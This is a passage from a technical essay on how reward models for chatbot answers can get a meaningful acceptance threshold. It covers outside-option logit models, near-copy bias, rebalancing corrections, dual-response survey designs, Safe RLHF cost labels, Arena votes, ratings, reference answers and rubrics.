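At a reward of zero, judges accept the answer half the time. Rho and Lee count any answer with a positive reward as acceptable, so an answer that 49 percent of judges would reject still qualifies. A shop may want a higher acceptance rate. A rate of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, which requires a reward of $\log 9$, or about 2.2, and a rate of 99 percent requires about 4.6. On the order-number prompt, only the longer answer would pass a 90 percent rule. It has a reward of 3 and an acceptance rate of 95 percent, while the short answer has a reward of 1 and an acceptance rate of 73 percent.

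This is a practical advantage over an ordinary reward score, because the developer can choose an acceptance rate and calculate the cut-off. But the calculation is only as accurate as the assumption about noise, and it applies to one answer at a time. If a judge sees two answers with a reward of zero, the formula gives a one-third chance of rejecting both. With sixteen such answers, the chance of rejecting them all falls to one in seventeen.

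The same arithmetic applies to bad answers. A judge who sees the bare link to the refund policy, with a reward of −3, accepts it about 5 percent of the time. If the judge sees sixteen answers this bad, the formula gives a 44 percent chance of accepting one, because it assumes that each answer has its own independent noise and so another chance of being accepted. That assumption is believable for sixteen different answers, but not for the same link shown sixteen times.

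### Copies and near-copies

The weakness comes from a property of the multinomial logit called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or Luce's axiom. It requires the odds between any two options to stay the same regardless of which other options are available. Rho and Lee call it a tolerable approximation in their setting but note that correlated alternatives would need a richer model of the noise. Two answers from the same generator to the same prompt may well be correlated.

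Take an answer that judges accept half the time when they see it alone, so that its reward should be zero. Now show them two exact copies. The second copy gives nobody a new reason to accept, so judges still reject the pair half the time. A network trained on such pairs gives both copies the same score $r$ and fits the rejection rate:

$$\frac{1}{1+2e^{r}}=\frac12\quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{r}=\frac12\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=-0.69.$$

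The fitted reward is −0.69 instead of 0, so the network predicts that a judge who sees the answer alone will accept it only a third of the time. With $n$ copies the error is $-\log n$, which is −2.8 for sixteen copies.

Answers that differ from each other can give the same result. If half the judges are lenient enough to accept any answer on offer and the other half are strict enough to accept none, only the lenient half will accept an answer from any pair, and the fitted reward is again −0.69. The formula allows for some variation in strictness through the noise on the outside option, but it fixes the size of that variation.

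A constant error of this kind would do limited harm, since the developer could move the cut-off. But the error can differ between prompts. A generator asked twice for the melting point of gold may write nearly the same sentence both times, while two birthday poems it writes may have little in common. The factual answers would then get rewards that are too low compared with those of the poems, and the reward model would appear to have learned a stricter standard for facts.

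#### Evidence from similar models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the underlying rule on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. If each model has a single Bradley-Terry score, two models' results against others should predict how often one beats the other. They found that votes between related models were more one-sided than the scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their decisive votes, but their results against the same other models implied 60.3 percent. Relative to unrelated pairs, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied for two versions of one model, 1.26 times for two sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company.

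This fits an old idea from choice theory that people compare near-copies on the few details where they differ. Shared strengths and weaknesses cancel out, so a small advantage decides the vote. But these results concern the average strength of models over many prompts, while a reward model scores an answer to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues say that the failure need not carry over.

Bakshi and colleagues' second test comes closer to the problem of copies. They asked four language models to judge sets of three answers and choose one. In some sets, the third answer came from a close relative of the model that wrote the first, and in others from an unrelated model of similar strength. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between the first and second answers should not depend on the third. But a related third answer took votes mostly from the first, shifting the log-odds by 0.10 (95 percent interval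 0.05 to 0.16). When they compared choices within each prompt, which is more relevant to a reward model, the average shift was only 0.03 and the interval included zero, though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. None of the judges could reject all three answers, so the test doesn't measure how near-copies change acceptance.

#### A model with nests

The usual repair is the nested logit, which puts similar options in a group, or nest, and lets their noise be correlated. If both answers are in one nest and rejection stands outside it, the probability of rejecting both is

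$$\Pr(\text{reject both})=\frac{1}{1+\big(e^{R_1/\lambda}+e^{R_2/\lambda}\big)^{\lambda}},\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1.$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is Rho and Lee's formula. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, only the better answer counts, so a second copy of it adds nothing. For two answers of equal quality, an ordinary multinomial logit would underestimate the reward by $(1-\lambda)\log 2$.

In a nested logit, log-odds within a nest grow by a factor of $1/\lambda$, so a measured multiplier can be used to estimate the error. Bakshi and colleagues also examined human choices between summaries and found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs written by the same language model. That corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.85 and an error of 0.10, which would make an answer with a true acceptance rate of 50 percent appear to have a rate of about 47.5 percent. The estimate is fragile because the effect did not show up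 in the training part of the summary data alone, and because it depends on treating pairs from different models as uncorrelated. Still, it suggests that the error is small for ordinary pairs from one language model and serious mainly when the model repeats itself.

A simpler precaution is to show judges only one answer for some prompts. The likelihood already allows this, and how often judges accept that answer measures $\sigma(R)$ without any assumption about a second answer. If rewards fitted to pairs predict too few of these acceptances, the developer has direct evidence of correlation.

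### Too few rejections

Judges who see answers from a good generator may reject only a tenth of the pairs. A developer might then want to even out the data, for example by keeping all the rejections and only one in nine of the acceptances. Rho and Lee warn that this must be avoided. Let $Q$ be the true share of records in which judges chose an option, and $H$ its share after rebalancing. The fitted reward is then

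$$R'(x,y_i)=R(x,y_i)+\left[\log\frac{H(i)}{Q(i)}-\log\frac{H(0)}{Q(0)}\right].$$

In the example, rejections rise from 10 to 50 percent of the records, and the share for each of the two positions in the pair falls from 45 to 25 percent. The bracket is $\log(0.556)-\log(5)$, or about −2.2. An answer that nine in ten judges would accept now has a reward of zero.

The formula follows from a result in *Definition of Samples* (Heckman, 2023), which shows that sampling people by what they chose multiplies the probability of each choice by the ratio of its share in the sample to its share in the population. Dropping eight in nine acceptances therefore cuts the odds of acceptance to a ninth on every prompt, which lowers the log-odds by 2.2.

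For this warning, Rho and Lee rely on Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*. But that work was meant to make such samples usable. Manski and Lerman wanted to study how people travel to work without the expense of visiting them at home. It was cheaper to interview rail passengers at the station and drivers at the parking lot, even though this fixed the share of each group in advance. They set out to develop a suitable estimator for data of this kind, and the one they proposed gives each record the weight

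$$w=\frac{Q(\text{choice made})}{H(\text{choice made})}.$$

Rejections in the example would get a weight of $0.1/0.5=0.2$ and acceptances a weight of $0.9/0.5=1.8$. *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples* (Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden, 2006) includes this method among those whose estimates converge on the true values as data accumulate. *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, part of the documentation for the software package choicer, lists the conditions, which include a correct choice model and correct population shares. The shop can easily get the shares right if it records the rejection rate before discarding anything.

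Imbens (1992), in *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models*, notes that Manski and Lerman's weighted estimator is inefficient, meaning that other methods get more precise results from the same data.

A developer can fit the multinomial logit without weights. *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data* (Hosek, 1979) states that unweighted data of this kind still give consistent estimates of everything except the intercepts (constant terms). In the reward model, the bracket is the same for every answer and prompt if the developer rebalances the whole dataset at one rate, so adding 2.2 back to each score restores the zero. Rho and Lee write that rebalancing corrupts both the scale and the offset of the reward, but in their formula it changes only the offset. Since a developer can correct the offset, their warning is too strong as a ban on all rebalancing,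 though it is right about rebalancing without a correction.

If a developer equalises rejections separately within each topic, the bracket differs by topic, so the correction must too. The simple correction fails for the nested logit. Bierlaire and colleagues showed this with simulated choices between a train, a car and a planned high-speed line in Switzerland. They raised the share of train passengers from 13 percent in the population to 60 percent in their samples, then fitted a nested logit without correcting for the change. Most of the estimates, not just the constants, differed significantly from the true values. A developer who uses nests to deal with near-copies should therefore use weights after rebalancing.

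Developers usually have little reason to rebalance, because they have already paid for the labels. A better way to get more rejections is to collect more answers to difficult prompts. Bierlaire and colleagues distinguish selection by known characteristics, which leaves the ordinary likelihood valid, from selection by the choice itself. Picking prompts by topic or length before anyone judges the answers is selection of the first kind.

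Rho and Lee also treat the rejection rate as a measure of the generator. If the rate is very high, they recommend training the generator further on good examples. If it is very low, they suggest that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model may be enough. That suits a developer who only wants to rank good answers. But at a rejection rate of 2 percent, a shop that answers 100,000 requests a month would still disappoint 2,000 customers, and a Bradley-Terry model would not identify them.

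### From choices to test labels

To test a trained reward model, Rho and Lee label answers from held-out choices as acceptable or unacceptable. They label an answer acceptable if the judge chose it, and label every answer in a set unacceptable if the judge rejected them all. When the judge chose one answer from a pair, they leave the other unlabeled, because the judge may have found it either good but second-best or useless.

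The thousand judgements on each example prompt would produce 1,253 acceptable labels and 1,494 unacceptable ones, and would leave 1,253 appearances of an answer unlabelled. Of these unlabelled appearances, 844 are of the short answer to the order-number question, which is 1 unit above the threshold. The judge preferred the longer answer each time, so the test excludes the short one. The excluded cases are therefore often decent answers shown beside better ones, and a guardrail that wrongly blocked many of them could still do well on the test.

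If the multinomial logit is correct, the remaining labels have the right proportions for each answer. The short answer has 114 acceptable labels and 42 unacceptable ones, so 73 percent are acceptable, as $\sigma(1)$ predicts. With two exact copies, the proportions are wrong. Judges who accept the pair half the time choose each copy a quarter of the time and reject both half the time, so only a third of each copy's labels are acceptable, which matches the faulty reward of −0.69. A test built from pairs of near-copies would therefore make the faulty rewards learned from such pairs look correct.

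Rho and Lee recommend three standard measures for this test. Precision is the share of answers accepted by the reward model that are labeled acceptable. Recall is the share of answers labeled acceptable that the model accepts. The false positive rate is the share of answers labeled unacceptable that the model accepts. Rho and Lee acknowledge that the test uses one judge's noisy choice in place of the average opinion, which nobody observes.

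The noise limits how well even a perfect reward model can score on these measures. On the labels above, a model that accepts both answers to prompt B and rejects both answers to prompt A would have a precision of 92 percent, a recall of 76 percent and a false positive rate of 6 percent, even though it would be right about the average judge every time. A recall of 76 percent could therefore come from a poor model on easy prompts or a perfect one on prompts like these, and telling which would require repeated judgements of the same answers.

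### How to ask the question

Marketing researchers have long faced the same measurement problem. In a conjoint survey, people see several versions of a product and choose the one they would buy, often with the option of buying none. Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, point out that a person who chooses "none" gives no information about which product was better. On the headphones prompt, 705 of a thousand judgements would therefore give no information about which answer was better.

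Their remedy is the dual response, in which people first choose the best product without being able to refuse, then answer a second question that lets them reject it. Sawtooth Software's *None Option/Dual-Response None*, a page in the manual for its survey program, describes the second step as a yes-or-no question about whether the person would really buy the product they picked. In *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured a 30 percent gain in statistical efficiency over the single question.

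Dual responses fit the model of Rho and Lee with little change. Under Gumbel noise, which answer has the highest utility is independent of how high that utility is. If the same noise applies to both questions, the probability of a complete response is therefore a simple product. For a judge who finds the first answer better but still rejects it, this is

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}\times\frac{1}{1+e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

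The first factor is the Bradley-Terry probability, and the second is the probability of rejecting both answers. The network then learns about both the ranking and the threshold from every judgement.

However, the format also moves the zero, the boundary between buying and not buying. According to Sawtooth Software, people refuse far more often in the two-step format than when "none" is simply one of the options. Many researchers believe the higher rate is closer to what people do in shops, but the company advises users to treat the share of refusals as relative, not absolute. It also reports that split-sample experiments by Brazell and colleagues found no significant differences in the other estimates, after adjusting for scale. The format therefore affects the order of the products much less than it affects the boundary, which is a problem for a reward model meant to learn that boundary.

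Hung and colleagues attribute the difference to budgets, which the people in their data considered in the second question but not in the first. Someone judging chatbot answers might similarly choose the more helpful answer and only then consider whether the shop could get into trouble for sending it. If so, acceptability involves something the comparison does not measure, and subtracting one threshold from a single quality score is too simple.

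*To Buy or Not to Buy*, an article in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, argues that asking about acceptance first leads people to evaluate each product by itself, which makes their decision to refuse depend more on features that all the products share. This matters when both answers have the same flaw. For example, neither answer to the headphones prompt explains what happens with a faulty product. A judge comparing the answers can overlook this omission because it doesn't help to choose between them, but is more likely to notice it when considering each answer separately.

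People may also refuse because they cannot decide which option is better. Dhar (1997) proposed that this uncertainty can make people put off a choice. A judge with two equally good birthday poems might then choose "neither", and the reward model would learn that both are bad. Brazell and colleagues found that refusals depended more on how attractive the products were than on how hard the decision was. They also found little systematic violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives when they added or removed the no-choice option. Both findings support using rejections as a sign of low quality, although choosing between products with a few listed features is easier than comparing two long texts. Parker and Schrift (2011), however, argue in *Rejectable Choice Sets* that a no-choice option changes how people decide even when they don't use it.

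For a chatbot, the most useful design would ask the two questions that Chen and colleagues recommend, which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, and would allow a tie in the first. The tie gives undecided judges an alternative to rejecting both answers, and asking about each answer shows whether the less preferred one is also acceptable. The acceptability question should also state what happens after a rejection, because the threshold depends on it. Since most of this evidence comes from surveys about products, a developer should test different wordings on random groups of judges, using the same saved answers. If 50 percent of judges accept an answer under one wording and 60 percent under another, the reward's zero point differs by 0.4.

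## What other data can give a reward a meaningful zero?

Before Rho and Lee's proposal, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had judges give a verdict on the safety of each answer as well as compare answers. They wanted a chatbot that was helpful without being harmful, so they trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Comparisons were enough for the reward model, but the cost model also needed a boundary between harmless and harmful answers, because they planned to keep the chatbot on the harmless side.

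### A virtual answer with a cost of zero

Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, ranking the two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Both answers in a pair could be safe, or both unsafe.

Let $C(x,y)$ be the cost of an answer, which is higher for more harmful answers. Let $y_h$ be the answer that the annotator ranked as more harmful and $y_l$ the other one. The label $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one. The loss for one comparison is

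$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_h)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big).$$

The comparison term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, so adding the same amount to the cost of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it, but does change the two label terms. For example, a safe answer with a cost of −2 contributes 0.13 to the loss through its label. If the network added 5 to all the costs on that prompt, the answer's cost would be 3 and its label would contribute 3.05.

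Dai and colleagues explain the label terms by imagining a virtual answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator finds $y$ more harmful than $y_0$ is

$$\sigma\big(C(x,y)-C(x,y_0)\big)=\sigma\big(C(x,y)\big),$$

which is what the loss uses for an unsafe answer. For a safe answer, the virtual answer is the more harmful of the two, and the probability is $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. Labelling an answer is therefore equivalent to comparing it with a borderline answer that nobody has to write.

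If $R=-C$, this is Rho and Lee's formula for an answer judged alone, with the virtual answer as the outside option. When a judge sees two answers, Rho and Lee collect one verdict on the whole set, whereas Safe RLHF collects a label for each answer. Safe RLHF therefore doesn't treat two near-copies as two independent chances of acceptance, and they don't shift the zero defined by the labels.

Dai and colleagues used the zero as a limit during training. Ideally, every answer from the chatbot would have a cost of zero or less, but they could not enforce this, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. This requirement is weaker, since nine answers with a cost of −1 and one plainly harmful answer with a cost of +8 still average −0.1. Still, after three rounds of training, annotators judged 2.45 percent of the chatbot's answers harmful, down from 53.08 percent for the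 starting model.

They also tested whether the cost model needs both kinds of data. When they used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, the chatbot's harmlessness improved much less. Without the labels, they had no boundary to hold the average cost to, so they had to subtract the cost from the reward at a fixed weight. They tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the full method.

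These experiments measure how well the chatbot learned, not whether the zero was in the right place. The share of test answers that fell on the correct side of zero is a better check. It was 95.6 percent in the first round and about 85 percent in the next two, after researchers began adding prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

### Do comparisons push harmless answers over the line?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the Safe RLHF cost model's zero is in the wrong place because the model reacts to alarming words whatever the answer means. In one of their examples, someone writing a novel asks how a character could pick a lock. The answer says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model gave it 0.80, on the harmful side. It also gave 0.70 to an answer that refused to explain how to trick officials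 into revealing information and called the practice dangerous and unethical.

Comparisons can push a harmless answer's cost above the threshold for harm. An annotator can rank one harmless answer as more harmful than another, and the comparison term then raises the first answer's cost, while its label lowers it. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, and work through a small example in which this happens.

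However, their example counts each answer's label once, while the Safe RLHF loss includes both labels in every comparison. This changes the result. Suppose annotators rank a harmless answer as more harmful than five other harmless answers, whose costs stay at −1. If its label counts $m$ times, its cost $C$ settles where the upward and downward pushes are equal:

$$5\,\sigma(-1-C)=m\,\sigma(C).$$

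The cost is about 0.8, on the harmful side, with $m=1$, but −0.5, on the harmless side, with $m=5$, as in the actual loss. The harmless answer in Pandit and colleagues' example also moves to the harmless side, with a cost of −0.45, if its label counts in every comparison.

More generally, when a harmless answer has a cost of exactly zero, each label pushes that cost down with a strength of 0.5, and each comparison with an answer whose cost is below zero pushes it up with a strength of less than 0.5. The cost can rise above zero only if annotators ranked the answer as more harmful than one whose cost is already above zero.

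This argument assumes that each answer's cost can change independently, but a network computes all the costs from the same weights. If the more harmful answer in a pair usually mentions locks, poison or fraud, the network may learn to raise the cost of any answer that mentions them, including a refusal. So the criticism could be right about the cost model even though the worked example doesn't support it.

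Pandit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF's own test data. The Safe RLHF cost model correctly classified all 534 unsafe answers but only 44 of the 466 safe ones. They then trained a model on the Safe RLHF training data using only the labels. It got 526 of the unsafe answers and 444 of the safe ones right.

The difference is very large, but this result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. It implies that the Safe RLHF cost model was right 57.8 percent of the time, while Dai and colleagues reported at least 84.5 percent. The two figures can't both describe the same model on the same kind of data with the same cut-off. The counts also don't show whether the model separated the two groups badly or separated them well but put the zero in the wrong place. A developer could correct the second problem by moving the cut-off.

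Comparing the two studies also doesn't isolate the effect of the comparison terms, because the studies used different starting models. Pandit and colleagues started from a version of Llama 2 that already had chat and safety training, while Dai and colleagues worked with the first generation of Llama. A fair test would train the same network on the same answers with and without the comparison terms, then show the distribution of scores for safe and unsafe answers.

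The evidence on training a chatbot is similarly mixed. Pandit and colleagues kept Safe RLHF's training method but replaced its cost model with theirs. On 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test of attempts to get around safety training, the share of answers that people judged safe rose from 57 to 71 percent. This seems to contradict Dai and colleagues' finding that a classifier works worse, but better data may explain the improvement. Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model on 2,500 examples they had selected for the purpose, including harmless answers with alarming words.

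### Labels for single answers

A reward can get a meaningful zero without any comparisons, as in the labels-only model. When each judge sees only one answer, Rho and Lee's method becomes ordinary logistic regression on acceptances and rejections. A shop could collect such labels cheaply by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, although customers who press a button may differ from those who don't.

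However, these labels contain little information about differences between good answers. If two answers lie 3 and 5 units above the threshold, judges would accept them 95 and 99 percent of the time, so almost every label would be the same. The shop would need about 18 times as many judges to measure the gap with labels as to measure it equally precisely with comparisons, even if every judge labelled both answers. For answers 1 unit above and 1 unit below the threshold, it would need only 7 percent more judges. Labels are therefore efficient near the threshold, where the decision to accept or reject is hardest, and comparisons are better for ranking answers far above it.

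The instructions to annotators also determine where the zero falls. Pandit and colleagues told theirs to mark any answer with information that could assist harm as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. An answer explaining how attackers break into servers would therefore fall on the unsafe side of zero, even if the user were a system administrator trying to protect one. If annotators were told to consider the user's purpose, the same answer could fall on the safe side.

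Some methods use single-answer labels to train the generator directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed one of these, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), in 2024, and Jung and colleagues proposed binary classifier optimization in the same year. Neither method trains a separate reward model. Instead, an answer has an implicit reward proportional to

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

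where $\pi$ is the probability that the generator now gives the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training. Both methods measure this reward from a reference point that they calculate from many examples and share between prompts.

That is a reasonable way to train a generator, but it does not produce an acceptability threshold for each prompt. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so if training makes the labelled bad answers to a hard prompt less likely, it must make other answers that nobody has judged more likely. Unlike the level of an anchored reward, the overall level of the implicit rewards on a prompt therefore cannot simply follow the labels.

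### Votes on whole models

Chatbot Arena collects verdicts on a much larger scale, through the "both are bad" votes whose drift Chen and colleagues measured. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these votes in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* to predict how well different language models would do on a particular prompt, training networks on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. Given a prompt $x$, the network assigns each model $m$ a coefficient $\beta_m(x)$ that works like a Bradley-Terry score.

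The Rao-Kupper model, a 1967 extension of Bradley-Terry, allows for ties but has no place for "both are bad" votes. Frick and colleagues therefore added a fictitious "bad" model with a coefficient of zero, and called the result the grounded Rao-Kupper model. With $\varphi_m=e^{\beta_m(x)}$, it gives

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_A+\lambda\varphi_B+1},\qquad P(\text{both bad})=\frac{1}{1+\varphi_A+\varphi_B}.$$

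The formula for $B$ is the same with the letters swapped, and a tie has the remaining probability. The tie parameter $\lambda$ is at least 1 and can differ between prompts. At $\lambda=1$, ties have zero probability and the other formulas are the same as Rho and Lee's for two answers. So Frick and colleagues published an equivalent formula in March 2025, seven months before Rho and Lee, but used it to score models instead of answers.

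Applying the formula with $\lambda=2$ to the earlier examples, as if the scores belonged to models, gives these predictions for a thousand votes:

| | Both bad | Tie | Worse one wins | Better one wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, broken headphones | 705 | 16 | 28 | 251 |
| Prompt B, order number | 42 | 139 | 62 | 757 |

Allowing ties doesn't change the number of "both bad" votes, because $\lambda$ doesn't appear in that formula. All the ties come from votes that would otherwise have gone to a winner, so adding a tie button would not move the zero. But this is an assumption about voters, and someone faced with two equally mediocre answers might reject both if there were no tie button.

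Frick and colleagues interpret $\sigma(\beta_m)$ as a rough measure of a model's reliability, or how often its answers exceed the voter's minimum standard. For example, they found that GPT-4o-mini and the stronger model o1 were about equally reliable at writing suspenseful horror stories, but not at arithmetic. The percentages need some caution. Arena voters always see two answers, so to get the acceptance rate for a single answer, the formula has to make the same independent-noise assumption as Rho and Lee's.

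Their main practical success, a router that sends each prompt to the model with the highest coefficient, doesn't test the zero either. The best version scored 1389 on the Arena, compared with 1364 for the strongest single model it could choose. As in Hasanaliyev and colleagues' routing experiment, the router compares models on the same prompt, so it would have done equally well with a badly placed zero.

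A larger limitation for selecting answers is that the network reads the prompt but not the answers. If one generator writes sixteen answers about the headphones, all sixteen get the same coefficient, even if one is excellent and the rest are useless, so the method is unsuitable for choosing between them. But it could identify a hard prompt before the generator writes anything, so the shop could send the customer directly to a human agent.

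### A label that was thrown away

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) could have provided similar data for individual answers. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers. They chose between six degrees of preference, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or said that neither answer was valid. They could not choose a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look closely at small differences.

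They coded "neither" as −100 and excluded it. They describe excluding individual verdicts rather than every comparison that received one. If one of four annotators rejected both answers and the other three picked a winner, the comparison could stay in the dataset with three votes, and the final preference would not show the rejection. If all four rejected both answers, no preference would remain.

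Few verdicts were probably lost. Fewer than 10 percent of the pairs had under three usable judgements, and some of those had too few because annotators had skipped the task. Rejections were rare because annotators were instructed to use that option only when both answers were so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

The guidelines for a successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), are more explicit. They reserve the "neither" option for "egregious issues" and require both answers to have a helpfulness rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. If both answers could be better but do what the prompt asked without a critical error, the annotator must state a preference. The rating requirement prevents annotators from using "neither" to avoid choosing between two good answers.

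Keeping these labels would therefore give the reward a zero, but a very low one. An annotator comparing the two answers about the headphones would probably prefer the one that gives the 30-day limit, because it is correct and partly answers the question, but the shop would still not want to send it. A reward model trained on such data would learn whether answers are too bad to be worth comparing, and the shop would have to set its own threshold above that zero.

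### Ratings

Annotators for Wang and colleagues' data also rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5 before comparing the pair. A network can learn to predict these ratings by minimising the squared difference between its score and the rating. Adding 2 to every score on a prompt would make its predictions wrong, so the ratings determine the level of the scores as well as their order.

Training on ratings need not make the ranking worse. On RewardBench, the model that Wang and colleagues trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, compared with 91.5 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 92.7 for a version that gave stronger preferences more weight. A model trained first on ratings and then on weighted comparisons scored 93.7. But the second stage uses only comparisons, so it doesn't preserve the zero.

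Ratings are also coarse. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness rating. Wang and colleagues suggest that people form different expectations when they rate answers individually. In early experiments, they also found that preferences calculated from ratings were poor training data for Bradley-Terry models.

The more serious problem for setting a threshold is that nobody asked annotators which ratings were acceptable. A developer can decide that 3 is good enough, but an annotator who gives a 3 may mean "I would send this" or "this is half right". The cut-off varies with the prompt only if annotators consider what the prompt demands when they rate.

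An ordinal model avoids treating the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. It gives each level a cut-point $\tau_k$ and predicts

$$P(\text{rating}\ge k)=\sigma\big(R(x,y)-\tau_k\big).$$

Adding the same constant to every reward and every cut-point doesn't change the predicted rating probabilities, so the developer can set one cut-point to zero. If annotators were told that 3 means "just good enough to send", the natural choice is $\tau_3=0$. An answer with a reward of 1 then has a 73 percent chance of getting at least a 3. If $\tau_5=3$, the same answer has a 12 percent chance of getting a 5.

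The cut-points must be the same for all prompts. If each prompt had its own, the network could add the same amount to all of that prompt's rewards and cut-points, and the level of the rewards would be undetermined again. With shared cut-points, accept-or-reject labels are the special case with only two rating levels. With more than two, the shop can later require a 4 instead of a 3 by raising the threshold from $\tau_3$ to $\tau_4$, without collecting new labels, provided that the distance between the rating levels is the same on every prompt.

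### Reference answers

Another way to set the zero is to subtract the score of a known answer. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on comparisons of summaries, then shifted all its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT in 2022, using answers that people had written as demonstrations. They noted that such a shift does not change the training loss. They shifted the scores to prepare them for training the generator, not to decide which answers to accept.

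A single shift of this kind cannot correct scores that are too high on one prompt and too low on another. Take the worst set of scores from the earlier table, with 8 added on prompt A and 5 subtracted on prompt B. Suppose a shop employee writes a reference answer to each prompt that lies 2 units above the threshold. The reward model gives the references 10 and −3, which average 3.5. Subtracting either this average or each prompt's own reference score gives:

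| | A, worse answer | A, better answer | B, worse answer | B, better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 5 | 7 | −4 | −2 |
| Minus the average reference score | 1.5 | 3.5 | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| Minus the reference score for that prompt | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

After the single shift, both bad answers have positive rewards and both good ones have negative rewards. The separate references remove the added amounts completely, but zero now means "as good as the employee's answer". The short answer to the order-number question gets −1, although customers would usually accept it. Moving the cut-off down to −2 would solve this, but only because both references are 2 units above the threshold. An employee who wrote a superb answer to one prompt and a barely adequate one to another would set a different standard for each.

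The reference must also not depend on how good the generator's answers are. If the reference were the generator's average answer, zero would fall near the middle of its scores, so about half of its answers to a hard prompt could look acceptable. This may partly explain why subtracting a prompt's average reference score made selection worse in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment.

Even with good references, the shop would need one for every new question, and if an employee has already written an acceptable answer, it is simplest to send that answer. Reference answers are therefore better suited to testing a reward model on a fixed set of prompts than to setting a threshold in live use. Safe RLHF's virtual answer avoids this problem because annotators judge which side of the boundary an answer falls on, and nobody has to write an answer that lies on it.

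### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of written criteria for judging an answer. Safe RLHF's safety labels work like a rubric, because an answer counts as safe only if it passes all 14 harm categories. For the headphones prompt, the shop might require an answer to state the refund limit correctly, explain what happens with a faulty product, tell the customer what to do next, and be polite.

Whether this creates a threshold depends on how the shop combines the criteria. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, gives each criterion between −10 and 10 points and reports an answer's total as a share of the points available. The scale is fixed, but someone still has to choose a pass mark. The answer about the 30-day limit meets two of the shop's four criteria, so it would pass if the mark were 50 percent, even though it omits what the customer most needs to know. If the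 shop made the explanation about faulty products compulsory, the answer would fail however polite it was.

A long list of compulsory criteria is likely to reject many good answers unless the grader, whether a person or a language model, is extremely accurate. If the grader judges each criterion correctly 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all 14 criteria will pass only 75 percent of the time.

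People write a rubric's criteria before they see the answers, so a bad batch of answers doesn't lower the standard. The standard stays the same until someone rewrites it, which makes rubrics useful for comparing models over several years. But a rubric can become out of date as customers' expectations change, and a customer may still reject an answer that meets every criterion.

A shop could combine these kinds of data. For example, it could use a rubric to check facts and policy, and use customers' labels to judge whether an answer is useful. The table includes Rho and Lee's outside option for comparison.

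| Kind of data | What the annotator is asked | What zero means | Does the zero vary with the prompt? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice with an outside option | Which answer do you choose, or do you reject them all? | Judges accept the answer half the time when they see it alone | Yes | Near-copies distort the zero |
| Comparison with safety labels | Which answer is more harmful, and is each one safe? | The boundary between safe and unsafe | The same 14 categories apply everywhere, but annotators judge each answer in context | Words associated with harm may raise the cost of harmless answers |
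| Arena votes | Which answer is better, are they tied, or are both bad? | A model whose answers would meet the voter's minimum standard half the time | Yes | Gives one score per model and prompt, not per answer |
| "Neither response is valid" | Which answer is better, or are both too bad to compare? | The boundary of being worth comparing, if the labels are kept | Yes, but it is low everywhere | Many unacceptable answers lie above zero |
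| Single-answer label | Is this answer acceptable? | Judges accept the answer half the time | Yes | Says little about differences between good answers |
| Rating or ordinal level | How good is this answer on a fixed scale? | The level that the developer chooses as the minimum | Only if annotators adjust their ratings to the prompt | A rating may not show whether the answer is acceptable |
| Average of reference answers | Write a good answer to each of many prompts | The average score of the references | No | Leaves errors in level between prompts |
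| Reference answer for each prompt | Write a good answer to this prompt | As good as the reference | Yes | Needs a reference of consistent quality for every prompt |
| Rubric with a pass rule | Does the answer meet each criterion? | The answer just passes | Yes, if each prompt has its own criteria | Misses whatever the criteria leave out |

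## Why does best-of-N sampling let bad answers through?

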